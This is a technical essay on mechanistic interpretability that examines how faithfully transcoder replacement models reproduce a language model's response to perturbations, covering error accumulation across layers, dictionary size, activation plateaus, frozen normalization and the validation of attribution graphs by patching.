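Here $e^\ell(0)$ is the error term recorded on the original prompt. The term $e^\ell(\delta) = \text{MLP}(x^\ell) - \text{TC}(x^\ell)$ is the one that the perturbed input would need. The disagreement then develops as follows:

1. At the perturbed layer the gap is zero, because both models received the same change. The first two terms vanish, and all the disagreement after one layer comes from an error term that should have changed and stayed constant.
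2. At the next layer the transcoder receives a slightly wrong input, and some features switch on or off wrongly. Take a feature with a threshold of 1 whose input would be 1.02 in the original's perturbed state. A gap that lowers this input to 0.97 turns the feature off, so an error of 5% in the input removes the feature's entire output.
3. The second layer has its own constant error term, which adds a new gap to the inherited one.
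4. Each later layer repeats steps 2 and 3 with a larger gap.

These gaps can build up quickly. Suppose the true response has length 1 at every layer, and each layer enlarges the existing gap by 20% and adds a new gap of length 0.2. If all the gaps point the same way, the total after $n$ layers is $1.2^n - 1$, which is 0.2 after one layer, 1.5 after five and 5.2 after ten. Without the enlargement, the totals would be 0.2, 1 and 2. This rough calculation is pessimistic because real gaps point in different directions and partly cancel.

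The constant error terms do the most harm where the dictionary lacks a feature for a concept the network uses, because the error term then carries that concept's whole contribution. If a perturbation removes the concept from the residual stream, the original MLP stops writing the contribution, but the replacement model continues to write it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and found that almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so most of what the replacement model writes on those tokens could not respond to a perturbation.

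In a CLT, a feature that switches wrongly at step 2 directly disturbs all the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that similar cascading errors often arise in iterative patching, which changes a feature and then recomputes the features in later layers through repeated encoding and decoding. For validating graphs, they preferred constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers. In the whole-model test, the replacement model's MLP outputs are not held fixed after the intervention layer, so errors can cascade.

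### Larger dictionaries do not agree better

The CLTs for the 18-layer model ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features. Reconstruction error fell as they grew, with a roughly fixed number of active features per token. Larger dictionaries did not respond more like the original model, although one would expect this from the smaller error terms that come with lower reconstruction error. One layer after the intervention, the largest dictionaries were slightly worse at reproducing the effects of upstream features. In later layers, they were also slightly worse at reproducing the direction of these effects and clearly worse at reproducing their size.

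The number of inactive features may explain this. The smallest CLT has about 18,000 features per layer and the largest about 590,000, but both activate a similar number per token. The test lets inactive features switch on, so a perturbation could push about 33 times as many features over their thresholds in the largest CLT as in the smallest. Each feature that switches on by mistake adds an output with no counterpart in the original network.

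Larger dictionaries also have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for features active on several of them. One feature in the 300,000-feature CLT was active on six prompts, while almost half the relevant features in the largest CLT were active on only one. A perturbation that barely affects the network's tendency to say "during" could move the input out of one narrow feature's range and into another's, or into a region that no feature covers.

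If this explanation is right, holding inactive features at zero should reduce size errors more for large dictionaries than for small ones. The slight loss of directional agreement would be harder to attribute to one cause, since wrongly activated and wrongly silenced features would both contribute to it.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders under perturbation

Under perturbation, CLTs and PLTs have broadly similar cosines, and which has the lower NMSE depends on the distance from the intervention. The PLT model has the lower error one layer later, but over several layers errors accumulate slightly faster in the largest PLT models.

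To make the comparison fair, Ameisen and colleagues scaled the perturbations so that layer 6 always changed by the same proportion. But a CLT feature also writes directly to layer 7 and beyond, so the total change can still differ when the intervention covers those layers.

If two models have the same cosine, any difference in NMSE must come from $(r - c)^2$, the term in the identity that depends on length. The PLTs' early advantage therefore probably comes from responses that are closer to the best length, although similar averages can hide differences between samples.

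The CLT's structure may explain this. Features that read from layers before the perturbation contribute to the output of layers after it, and those contributions do not change. If a layer 1 feature supplies a third of the MLP output at layer 10, that third stays fixed in the replacement model when a researcher perturbs the residual stream at layer 9. The original network computes all of layer 10's output from the perturbed input. In a PLT, only the error terms are fixed. The CLT's response just after a perturbation may therefore be too small, which would match the 0.6 solution of the identity, and that solution satisfies the identity as well as the right-size solution does.

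Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLTs' direct connections across layers help at longer distances by shortening the paths through the replacement model. On one prompt, a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the PLT's. Errors have fewer chances to compound over a shorter path. The benefit seems smaller than these path lengths would imply. If each step kept 80% of the alignment with the original model's response, the cosine would be 0.60 after 2.3 steps and 0.44 after 3.7, but the measured cosines for the CLT and PLT are broadly similar.

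Short paths also improve agreement only if the original network uses them. If the original network builds up "Copenhagen" step by step, as the PLT graph for the Zagreb prompt suggests, perturbing a middle step would weaken the later ones. A CLT that wrote the whole effect from layer 1 would not reproduce that weakening. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a shortcut of this kind in a toy model.

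CLTs have a slight advantage over PLTs under perturbation, and it appears only after several layers. Their advantage is much larger on scores that involve no perturbation. One of these, the replacement score, measures how much of a graph's influence on the output comes from the input tokens along paths that contain no error nodes. On a prompt about patent examiners, the CLT scored 0.61 and the PLTs scored 0.37.

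### Why the case studies succeed anyway

Ameisen and colleagues note that the decay with depth seems at odds with their case studies, in which interventions on the original network mostly had the effects that the attribution graphs predicted. They suspect a combination of factors is responsible. Their paper documents several differences between the case studies and the whole-model test, most of which make the case studies easier to pass.

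The most important difference is that the whole-model test compares entire response vectors, while the case studies mainly check whether a few chosen features and output tokens move in the predicted direction, which is a far easier test to pass. Suppose a residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and a downstream feature's encoder vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the true response, about three times what a random vector would typically have. If the replacement model's error pointed in a random direction, the model would predict the right sign for that feature about 99% of the time when the overall cosine between predicted and true responses was 0.6, and 84% of the time when it was 0.3. Errors in real networks probably lie along fewer directions, which makes signs harder to predict. With 100 effective dimensions, the figure at a cosine of 0.6 falls to about 77%. Still, most predictions about strongly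 affected features can be correct even when the whole vectors disagree substantially.

The case studies also usually perturb groups of similar features, which Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. Grouping would help if the features' errors were independent. Six features pushing the same way have six times the effect of one, while their combined error, if independent, would be only about 2.4 times as large (the square root of six). But features that write similar vectors probably have similar errors, so the benefit is likely smaller.

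Grouping can also hide disagreements between features, because a supernode can behave as predicted even if some of its members do not. A May 2026 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes CLT features that look alike by the usual measures, such as the text that activates them most, but have different causal effects on the model. One example is a set of features for the word "green" on a question about the colour of grass.

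The choice of layers also favours the case studies. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect, whereas their whole-model results average over the choice of intervention layer. A well-chosen range leaves less computation in which errors can build up. In a case study where the model completes a made-up acronym with "DAG", the features for "Analytics" act mostly through groups of features at layer 13 and later, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect to level off before layer 13. Holding MLP outputs fixed up to that point leaves about five layers to respond freely, and agreement is better over short distances.

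With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and constrained patching almost guarantees that an experiment will confirm it if the patched range extends to the target feature's layer. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say that the real test is of indirect effects, such as whether suppressing feature A changes feature C through feature B. After a few layers, the whole-model test mostly measures these indirect effects.

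The worst failures in the whole-model test are errors in the size of effects, which the case studies are poorly suited to detecting. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, rather than to zero, to change the model's output. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often used activations well above its normal level. They attribute this to interventions that capture the mechanisms only partly. Adjusting the strength until an effect appears can confirm that the effect exists and has the predicted sign, but not that it has the predicted size. The need for this adjustment suggests the size predictions were off in the case studies too.

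The two kinds of experiment also used partly different models, but this explains little of the difference in their results. Many case studies used Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the detailed whole-model results come from the 18-layer model. Haiku's largest CLT had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the 18-layer model's, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to respond more faithfully. The acronym case study used the 18-layer model.

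These differences are enough to make the results compatible, but their relative importance is unknown. A researcher could measure it by changing the whole-model test one step at a time, first perturbing supernodes instead of single features, then scoring only the features named in a graph, and then choosing the best layer range. If scores rose sharply when only the named features counted, the graphs would be accurate about the features that matter most and inaccurate about the rest of the network. If scores rose only after choosing the best layer range, the case studies would mainly reflect that choice.

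### Open models and the missing replication

The layer-by-layer results come from one research model at one company. Anthropic has not released its framework for training CLTs (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026, *CLT-Forge*), so outside researchers have to train their own. Several groups have done this for open models, but none seems to have published a repeat of the layer-by-layer test.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published the largest joint effort, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, in August 2025, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Lin (2025) reports in the review's announcement, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, that four teams developed and compared eleven types of transcoder across several models. The project released CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and Anthropic's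 research fellows supplied transcoders for Qwen3 4B.

Lin's announcement bases its evidence of faithfulness on steering experiments on particular circuits. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the "capital" features made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" features made it answer "Albany". Lin calls such results strong evidence for the proposed circuit but not proof. The Albany result supports the claim that the network represents the state separately from the request for a capital, but the experiment does not test how the thousands of other features in the graph respond.

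Other work on open models also focuses on individual circuits or on scores without perturbations. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses CLTs to trace one behaviour. BluelightAI, which released CLTs for Qwen3 models, traces how Qwen3-1.7B completes "Fact: The president of the United States in 2010 was" with "Barack", which the model predicts with 74% probability.

Draye and colleagues provide an open library for training CLTs and test it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They report that their CLTs explain 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a graph completeness score (the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features instead of error terms) of about 0.95. They conclude from these scores that the library reproduces the behaviour of earlier closed implementations. However, all three scores are measured on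 unperturbed prompts, so they don't measure whether the new CLTs lose agreement with depth as Anthropic's did.

The tools for a replication exist. The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total, which is within the range of sizes that Ameisen and colleagues tested. Training took 17 hours on eight GPUs, and their library connects to Circuit-Tracer, an open tool that can intervene on features. A replication would be especially informative if it covered several dictionary sizes, because the finding that larger dictionaries match the size of the response less well is the opposite of what one would expect from reconstruction error, and so far it comes from a single model.

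## How agreement depends on the size of the change

The scores for agreement at different depths hold only for the sizes of change that the researchers used. A replacement model can match the original network almost perfectly after a small change and poorly after a large one, or it can be wrong by the same proportion at every size. How the error varies with size depends on the slopes of the two models at the prompt and on how those slopes shift as the change grows.

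### From no change to a very small one

When the perturbation is zero, the local replacement model matches the original by construction. Cosine similarity and NMSE are undefined there, because both responses are zero and each metric would divide zero by zero. Meaningful scores start with small nonzero perturbations.

For a very small change, only slopes matter. If a layer turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $f(x)$, its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. A small change $\delta$ then produces the response

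$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J\delta$$

The NMSE for a change $\delta$ is $\|(J-\hat J)\delta\|^2 / \|J\delta\|^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the layer and $\hat J$ is the Jacobian of the transcoder that replaces it. Because both responses are linear in $\delta$, the NMSE depends on the direction of the change and on the two Jacobians, but not on the size of the change.

Two models can match on a prompt and still respond differently to every change in the input. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the original computes $2x$, the replacement computes $x$ plus a constant error of 1, and $x = 1$ on the prompt. Both models output 2. When $x$ rises by $\delta$, the original's output rises by $2\delta$ and the replacement's by $\delta$, so the NMSE is $\delta^2/(2\delta)^2 = 0.25$ whatever the size of $\delta$. The cosine similarity is 1 for every $\delta$, because both responses have the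 same sign.

To compare all the slopes of a layer at once, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, flatten each Jacobian into one long list of numbers and take the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\cos(J, \hat J) = \frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}\hat J_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \hat J_{ij}^2}}$$

The Jacobian cosine, which is computed at each data point and then averaged, is closely related to a perturbation test. A researcher would get the same number at each point by making tiny changes in random directions, averaging the dot products and squared lengths of the responses, and then computing a cosine from those averages. Like random perturbations, it therefore has the weakness of counting every input direction equally. Suppose the original's slopes are 3 for one input and 1 for another, and the replacement's are 3 and 0. The Jacobian cosine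 is 0.95, even though the replacement ignores the second input.

The number of active features limits a transcoder's Jacobian cosine. Olah describes the Jacobian of a ReLU layer as a sum of outer products, one for each active neuron, of its output weights and input weights. A transcoder's Jacobian is a similar sum over its active features, using their decoder and encoder vectors, so its rank (the number of independent directions in which it can respond) cannot exceed the number of active features. If an MLP responded equally strongly in 1,000 independent directions and a transcoder had 100 active features, the Jacobian cosine could not exceed $\sqrt{100/1000} \approx 0.32$. The real limit is higher because MLPs respond much more strongly in some directions than in others. Olah also suspects that many of the weak directions are by-products of superposition, which a transcoder doesn't need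 to reproduce.

On the 18-layer model from the circuit-tracing work, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the Jacobian cosine of transcoders appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. Their results are preliminary, and they scored replacements for individual layers, not a complete replacement model. Worse slopes could be a second reason that larger dictionaries agree less well under perturbation, besides having more features that a change can wrongly switch on. The Jacobian describes the response to a vanishingly small change, which switches no features on, so wrongly activated features can't explain the worse cosine.

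### Larger changes cross thresholds

The Jacobian describes a layer only near the prompt. As a change grows, neurons in the original and features in the replacement cross their thresholds, which changes the slopes. The two models may have different thresholds, so slopes that match for small changes can differ for larger ones.

Suppose the original network computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-2)$ with two neurons, and the replacement model computes only $\text{ReLU}(x)$. At $x = 1$ both output 1, so the error term is zero, and both have slope 1. The original's second neuron stays off until $x$ passes 2, so the outputs differ only beyond that point.

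| Change in $x$ | Original's response | Replacement's response | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 9/49 ≈ 0.18 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 81/361 ≈ 0.22 |

Agreement is perfect up to a change of 1, and the NMSE approaches 0.25 as the change grows further. The replacement with the wrong slope also scores 0.25, so a single test at a large size could not distinguish the two failures. The sign of the change also matters, because if $x$ falls, the second neuron never turns on and the models agree at every size.

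The Jacobian of a transcoder with JumpReLU can be accurate only for very small changes. A feature just below its threshold has a slope of zero, so the Jacobian omits the jump that a slight increase in the feature's input would cause. In a layer with hundreds of thousands of features, some are likely to be close to their thresholds on any prompt, so even a modest change may make the Jacobian inaccurate. Neurons with a smooth activation function change slope gradually, so the original network's Jacobian can stay accurate for larger changes.

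### Frozen normalization

Even a perfect set of transcoders would leave a mismatch, because only the original model recomputes its normalization denominators after a perturbation. If normalization simply divides a vector by its length, both models turn the activation vector (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8) before the perturbation.

When the vector doubles from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the original model divides by 10 and still gets (0.6, 0.8), so its response is zero. The frozen model still divides by 5 and gets (1.2, 1.6), twice its previous output. Scaling up the activation by any amount leaves the original's normalized vector unchanged, but the effect on the frozen model grows without limit.

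The disagreement is less extreme when the change is at right angles to the activation. Adding (−4, 3), which also has length 5, gives (−1, 7), with length 7.07. In the direction of the change, the normalized vector moves by 1 in the frozen model and by $5/7.07 \approx 0.71$ in the original. The original's output also shrinks along the activation's old direction, so its total response has length 0.77. The responses to right-angle changes of several sizes, for the same activation, compare as follows.

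| Length of change | Original's response length | Frozen response length | Cosine similarity | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 1.17 | 3 | 0.81 | 3.42 |

The original's normalized vector always has length 1, so its response can never be longer than 2. The frozen model's response has no such limit. At the largest change in the table, it is more than two and a half times as long as the original's but still points in roughly the right direction. This fits Ameisen and colleagues' suspicion that the missing denominators explain why response sizes deviate so much while their directions remain clearly correlated.

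Freezing the denominators matters much less for very small changes. The Jacobians of the frozen and unfrozen normalizations differ only along the activation, so in a space with 1,000 dimensions the cosine between them is about 0.9995. If frozen denominators cause most of the size errors, those errors should be small for slight changes and grow steeply as the change gets larger, except when the change lies largely along the activation.

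Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from freezing the denominator in GPT-2 Small's final LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. They removed each attention head's output just before this normalization, recorded how much the model's score for the correct next token changed, and then estimated the same change with the denominator frozen. Over 1,000 text sequences, the estimates were off by 49% of the true change's average size, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Changes the size of a head's normal output are therefore large enough for freezing a single denominator to matter.

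Their other results suggest that denominators are only part of the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, with a small loss in accuracy, and the error in the frozen estimates fell to zero. But attribution patching, which uses slopes to estimate how swapping an internal activation would affect the output, did not become significantly more accurate. The network's other nonlinearities still made these slope-based estimates inaccurate.

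*One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post, reports a similar result in an eight-layer toy transcoder model without attention. Two layers after a suppressed feature, a prediction that ignored threshold crossings had an NMSE of 0.37. Using frozen denominators in both the prediction and the true run lowered it only to 0.35. About 20 of the 96 features in each layer had crossed their thresholds. The experiment uses the toy model's own transcoders as the true network, so it provides little evidence about the gap between a transcoder and a real MLP. It also doesn't show how much the denominators contribute to Ameisen and colleagues' errors, because their replacement model lets features cross thresholds.

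### How real networks respond as a change grows

Several groups have gradually increased a perturbation inside a language model and recorded the effect. They measured only the original model, so any conclusions about replacement models are inferences from their results.

The early experiments used small models. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated an activation near the start of GPT-2 Small in random directions while keeping its length constant. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They called this region of little change an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with realistic statistics instead of a real activation, the output began to change immediately. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also describes plateaus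 around real activations but not around random ones.

Part of that flatness comes from the measure. The experiment scored the change in probabilities with the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change when the change is very small, and so always starts out flat. The comparison with random starting points partly controls for this. The distance between late-layer activations is easier to interpret. Lee's first write-up (2024) of the experiments in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that this distance grew in proportion to the length of a small perturbation, as the Jacobian predicts. A plateau is thus a region of low slope, where the network may still respond.

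Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another, in models including Qwen2-0.5B. They found stable regions with sharp boundaries, which became more defined with training and model size. If this trend continues, plateaus may be more pronounced in current models than in GPT-2.

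Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the cause of these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved that token's activation from its value in the first text to its value in the second. The output at first stayed close to that of the first text, forming a plateau, then switched quickly to that of the second. The plateaus were flatter and the switch sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The curves were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, although fine-tuning may have moved some of LayerNorm's role to other parts of that model.

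They also found that each MLP's sensitivity, measured by the overall size of its Jacobian, spiked at the boundary between plateaus, as did the number of neurons that switched on or off per unit of distance. Real networks behave somewhat like the two-neuron example, in that a region with fairly stable slopes ends where many neurons cross their thresholds.

### Some directions leave the plateau sooner

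The size at which the output starts to change sharply also depends on the direction of the push. Heimersheim and Mendel found that a push towards another real activation changed the output at a smaller size than a push towards a random one. They later lost confidence in this result because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* corrected the baselines and found little difference between real directions and random directions with matched statistics. In that study, pushes along sparse autoencoder features changed the output more than fully random pushes, but whether they changed it more than the matched random pushes depended on the type of autoencoder and its L0.

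*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the slope of the model's loss for very small changes was significantly larger along differences between real activations than along random directions, including random directions with adjusted statistics. Slopes can therefore differ by direction well before a perturbation reaches the edge of a plateau.

Recent experiments instead use contrastive directions, the differences between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one concept. Researchers built them for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female, using thirty matched prompts per class, and tested them on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They rotated the last token's activation at an early layer and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. In all three models, the response left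 the plateau at much smaller angles for contrastive directions than for random or sparse autoencoder directions. The autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* extends the work on contrastive directions to six models. It defines the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest rotation at which the downstream response passes a threshold, and takes the median response over 30 short text samples. In its example from Gemma-2-9B, the directions for wealth and gender produced a larger response than random directions on average, and did so in at least 63% of the samples at every angle.

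The study's main measurement compares pure directions with mixtures of two. It fits an exponent $p$ to the plateau-breaking angles. If two directions have the same plateau-breaking angle $\alpha$, the fitted formula gives the angle for an equal mixture as

$$\sin\alpha_{\text{mix}} = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}\,\sin\alpha$$

At $p = 2$, the mixture breaks out at the same angle as either direction alone, so the network responds no differently to the pure directions than to the mixture. Contrastive directions had a median $p$ of 2.30, and the control directions all had values close to 2. The difference was consistent but small in practice. At $p = 2.3$, if two directions each break out at 20 degrees, their mixture breaks out at about 21.

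Sparse autoencoder directions had a median $p$ of 2.19 in this test, between contrastive and random directions. This is consistent with the finding that they leave the plateau about as late as random directions, because the fit scales each direction by its own plateau-breaking angle. As a result, $p$ shows whether a mixture needs a larger perturbation than its parts to leave the plateau, but not how large a perturbation the parts need.

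The cause of plateaus is still uncertain. One theory is that networks correct the small errors that arise when features in superposition interfere with each other. The study lists other possibilities, including a general robustness learned in training and a tendency to pull activations back towards the region where real ones lie. A replacement model has to reproduce the flat response whatever its cause.

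### What plateaus could mean for replacement models

If the original responds weakly inside a plateau and the replacement does not, the NMSE could be worst for fairly small changes. Suppose that inside the plateau the original's response is 0.1 times the change and the replacement's is 0.5 times the change. The replacement's response is then five times as long as the original's, and the NMSE is 16 at any size within the plateau. If the original's response jumps to 5 at a change of 6, where the replacement's is 3, the NMSE falls to 0.16. Agreement would improve as the change grew, the opposite of what frozen normalization predicts.

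There is reason to expect transcoders to miss some of the damping. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus depend on the MLPs, which transcoders replace. If a transcoder's features do not react to a disturbance, the transcoder does not reproduce a plateau, because the disturbance continues down the residual stream at full length. To cancel the disturbance, the transcoder has to write a vector in the opposite direction.

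The limit on rank makes it hard for transcoders to reproduce the damping of disturbances that spread over many directions. If each layer's MLP removes 30% of any small disturbance in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, 2.8% of the disturbance's length remains after ten layers. If each transcoder has 100 active features and matches the MLP exactly in 100 directions, with no overlap between layers, each part of the disturbance shrinks only once over the ten layers. The transcoders then leave 70% of its length, about 25 times too much. Real damping is surely less uniform, but the example shows how large errors in size could arise without frozen denominators. It also suggests that the weak directions of an MLP's Jacobian, which Olah doubts are worth modelling, may matter collectively.

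This limit would affect a disturbance less if the transcoder represents its direction well, because a few features could represent the change. If the explanation is right, size errors should be larger for random directions than for upstream features. Plateaus may also help explain why interventions in case studies often need feature values well beyond the normal range, since a weaker intervention might stay within the plateau.

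### The missing sweep over size

Ameisen and colleagues note that NMSE is sensitive to the scale of the perturbation, but they do not report scores over a range of scales. No one else appears to have published such a sweep for a replacement model and the network it approximates.

A sweep could separate the possible causes, because each would leave a different pattern as the change grows.

| Cause of disagreement | Expected pattern as the change grows |
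|---|---|
| Wrong slopes at the prompt | NMSE above zero from the smallest change and roughly constant |
| Different thresholds | NMSE low at first, rising once neurons or features switch |
| Frozen denominators | Replacement's response increasingly too long, with direction less affected |
| Missing plateau | Replacement's response too long at small sizes, with NMSE falling once the original leaves its plateau |

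Real curves would probably mix these patterns, so evaluations would need to report the relative length of the responses along with the NMSE and cosine similarity. Expressing the size of each change as a fraction of the typical distance between activations would also make results from different layers and models easier to compare. In GPT-2 Small, two real activations at layer 6 are typically about 82 apart, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* tested perturbations up to a length of 101 to cover that distance.

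Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 models without LayerNorm would allow a cleaner test of the effect of freezing the denominators. A researcher could train transcoders on one of these models and run the same sweep on it and on a version with LayerNorm. The LayerNorm-free model has no denominators to freeze, so any remaining size errors there would have to come from the transcoders.

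## Whether attribution graphs predict the effect of changing a feature

The most common test of an attribution graph is narrower than a comparison of whole models. A researcher takes a prediction from the graph, such as "suppressing the Dallas features will weaken the Texas features", changes the Dallas features in the original network, and checks whether the Texas features weaken. Only the original network has to be run with the change, because the graph already contains the replacement model's prediction. The test gives direct evidence about particular circuits, but it covers only what the graph contains, and the usual procedure guarantees some of the outcomes.

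### From edges to influence

An edge gives the direct effect of one feature on another. Many of the effects that matter pass through several features, so a prediction about them has to add up all the paths between two nodes. Ameisen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Write the edges as a matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
2. Replace every weight with its absolute value. (Setting negative weights to zero is an alternative.)
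3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Call the result $A$.
4. Add up the paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of $A^k$ sums over the paths with $k$ edges from one node to another, and each path contributes the product of its edge weights. The sum over $k$ has finitely many nonzero terms because edges only run forward through the network. The entry of $B$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is the influence of node $s$ on node $t$. To get a node's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues average the rows of $B$ for the candidate output tokens, weighting each row by its token's probability.

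A graph with three nodes shows how this works. Feature $a$ is the only input to feature $b$, with an edge of +5. An output token receives +6 from $a$ and −4 from $b$, so its score is 2. With the nodes in the order $a$, $b$, output, the matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

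The influence of $a$ on the output is 1, of which 0.6 comes from the direct edge and 1 × 0.4 from the path through $b$. The influence of $b$ is 0.4.

Removing the features gives a different order. Setting $a$ to zero also switches $b$ off, so the output loses both the +6 and the −4, and its score falls by 2. Setting $b$ to zero raises the score by 4. Feature $b$ has twice the effect of $a$ but less than half its influence, because the influence calculation uses absolute values and so adds two paths that partly cancel in the network. Setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values would be worse here, since it would give $b$ no influence.

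Thresholds cause a second mismatch. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and positive contributions that add up to an input of 1.2, a source that supplies 0.3 of that input has an influence of 0.25. Removing that source lowers the input to 0.9 and switches the feature off. Therefore, only experiments on the original network can show whether influence is a useful guide to real effects.

### Changing a cross-layer feature without counting it twice

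To test a graph's prediction, a researcher has to change a feature of the replacement model in the original network, which doesn't contain that feature. With a per-layer transcoder, the researcher can simply subtract the feature's contribution from one MLP's output. A cross-layer feature contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers, and subtracting all of these contributions risks the same double counting as in the whole-model test.

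A feature might write one unit to the output of layer 2 and one to the output of layer 3, where layer 3 of the original network produces its unit only in response to layer 2's. If a researcher subtracts one unit at layer 2, layer 3 stops producing its unit without further intervention. Subtracting another unit at layer 3 brings the total change to three units, although the feature wrote only two.

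Ameisen and colleagues avoid the double count with constrained patching:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the activation $a$ of the feature.
2. Choose a range of layers and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the activation.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, add $(M-1)\,a\,d^\ell$ to the recorded MLP output, where $d^\ell$ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer.
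4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and let the original network compute all later layers itself, with attention fixed at the recorded patterns.

In the example, layers 2 and 3 each lose exactly one unit because layer 3's MLP cannot respond to the change. A factor of 0 removes the feature (ablation), and a factor of −1 reverses its contribution.

Constrained patching leaves out the effects of the change within the patched range of layers. If a researcher changes a layer 1 feature over layers 1 to 5, the change reaches features in layer 3, but the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 stay fixed. The procedure also omits whatever the feature writes after layer 5. Extending the range includes more of the feature's own contribution but blocks more of its downstream effects. A range that covered every layer would fix all the MLP outputs, so it would not test how the model responds.

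The acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", illustrates the trade-off. As its "Analytics" features are suppressed over a longer range of layers, the effect should level off and then shrink as the range nears the final layers, because a long range also prevents the later features that promote "DAG" from changing.

Iterative patching includes the effects of a change on later features within the patched range. The researcher changes the feature, recomputes later features layer by layer to the end of the range, and returns the resulting residual stream to the original network. The replacement model computes these effects without the original's MLPs. If a transcoder has learned a link that the original lacks, iterative patching therefore reproduces the link as if the original had it. Along with cascading errors, this is a reason to prefer constrained patching for validating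 graphs.

The choice between iterative and constrained patching matters to outside researchers because their tools set a default. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), an open library for building and testing attribution graphs, uses iterative patching unless the user selects constrained patching. A user who keeps the default partly tests the graph against the replacement model that produced it.

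### Why direct edges almost always pass

With attention frozen, constrained patching is nearly guaranteed to confirm a direct edge, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The graph computes the edge from $s$ to $t$ as $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ comes from the decoder vectors of $s$, the frozen attention and the encoder vector of $t$. The experiment changes the residual stream along the same decoder vectors, carries the change through the same frozen attention, and reads it with the same encoder vector. Multiplying the activation of $s$ by $M$ therefore changes the input to $t$ by $(M-1)\,a_s w_{s \to t}$. For example, if the edge is 3, removing $s$ lowers the input to $t$ by 3.

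The guarantee that Ameisen and colleagues describe holds only if the intervention range extends to the layer where the target reads. If the range stops earlier, MLPs between the source and the target can still respond, and the match may be imperfect. In a chain A → B → C → X, where X is an output token, suppressing A therefore lowers B almost automatically, but whether C and X also fall depends on whether the original network's MLPs pass the change along.

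Confirming a link from A to B is also weak evidence that the network uses B. The transcoder computes B's activation from the original network's residual stream. A drop in that activation confirms that the stream moved along B's encoder vector, which can happen even if no later part of the network depends on that direction.

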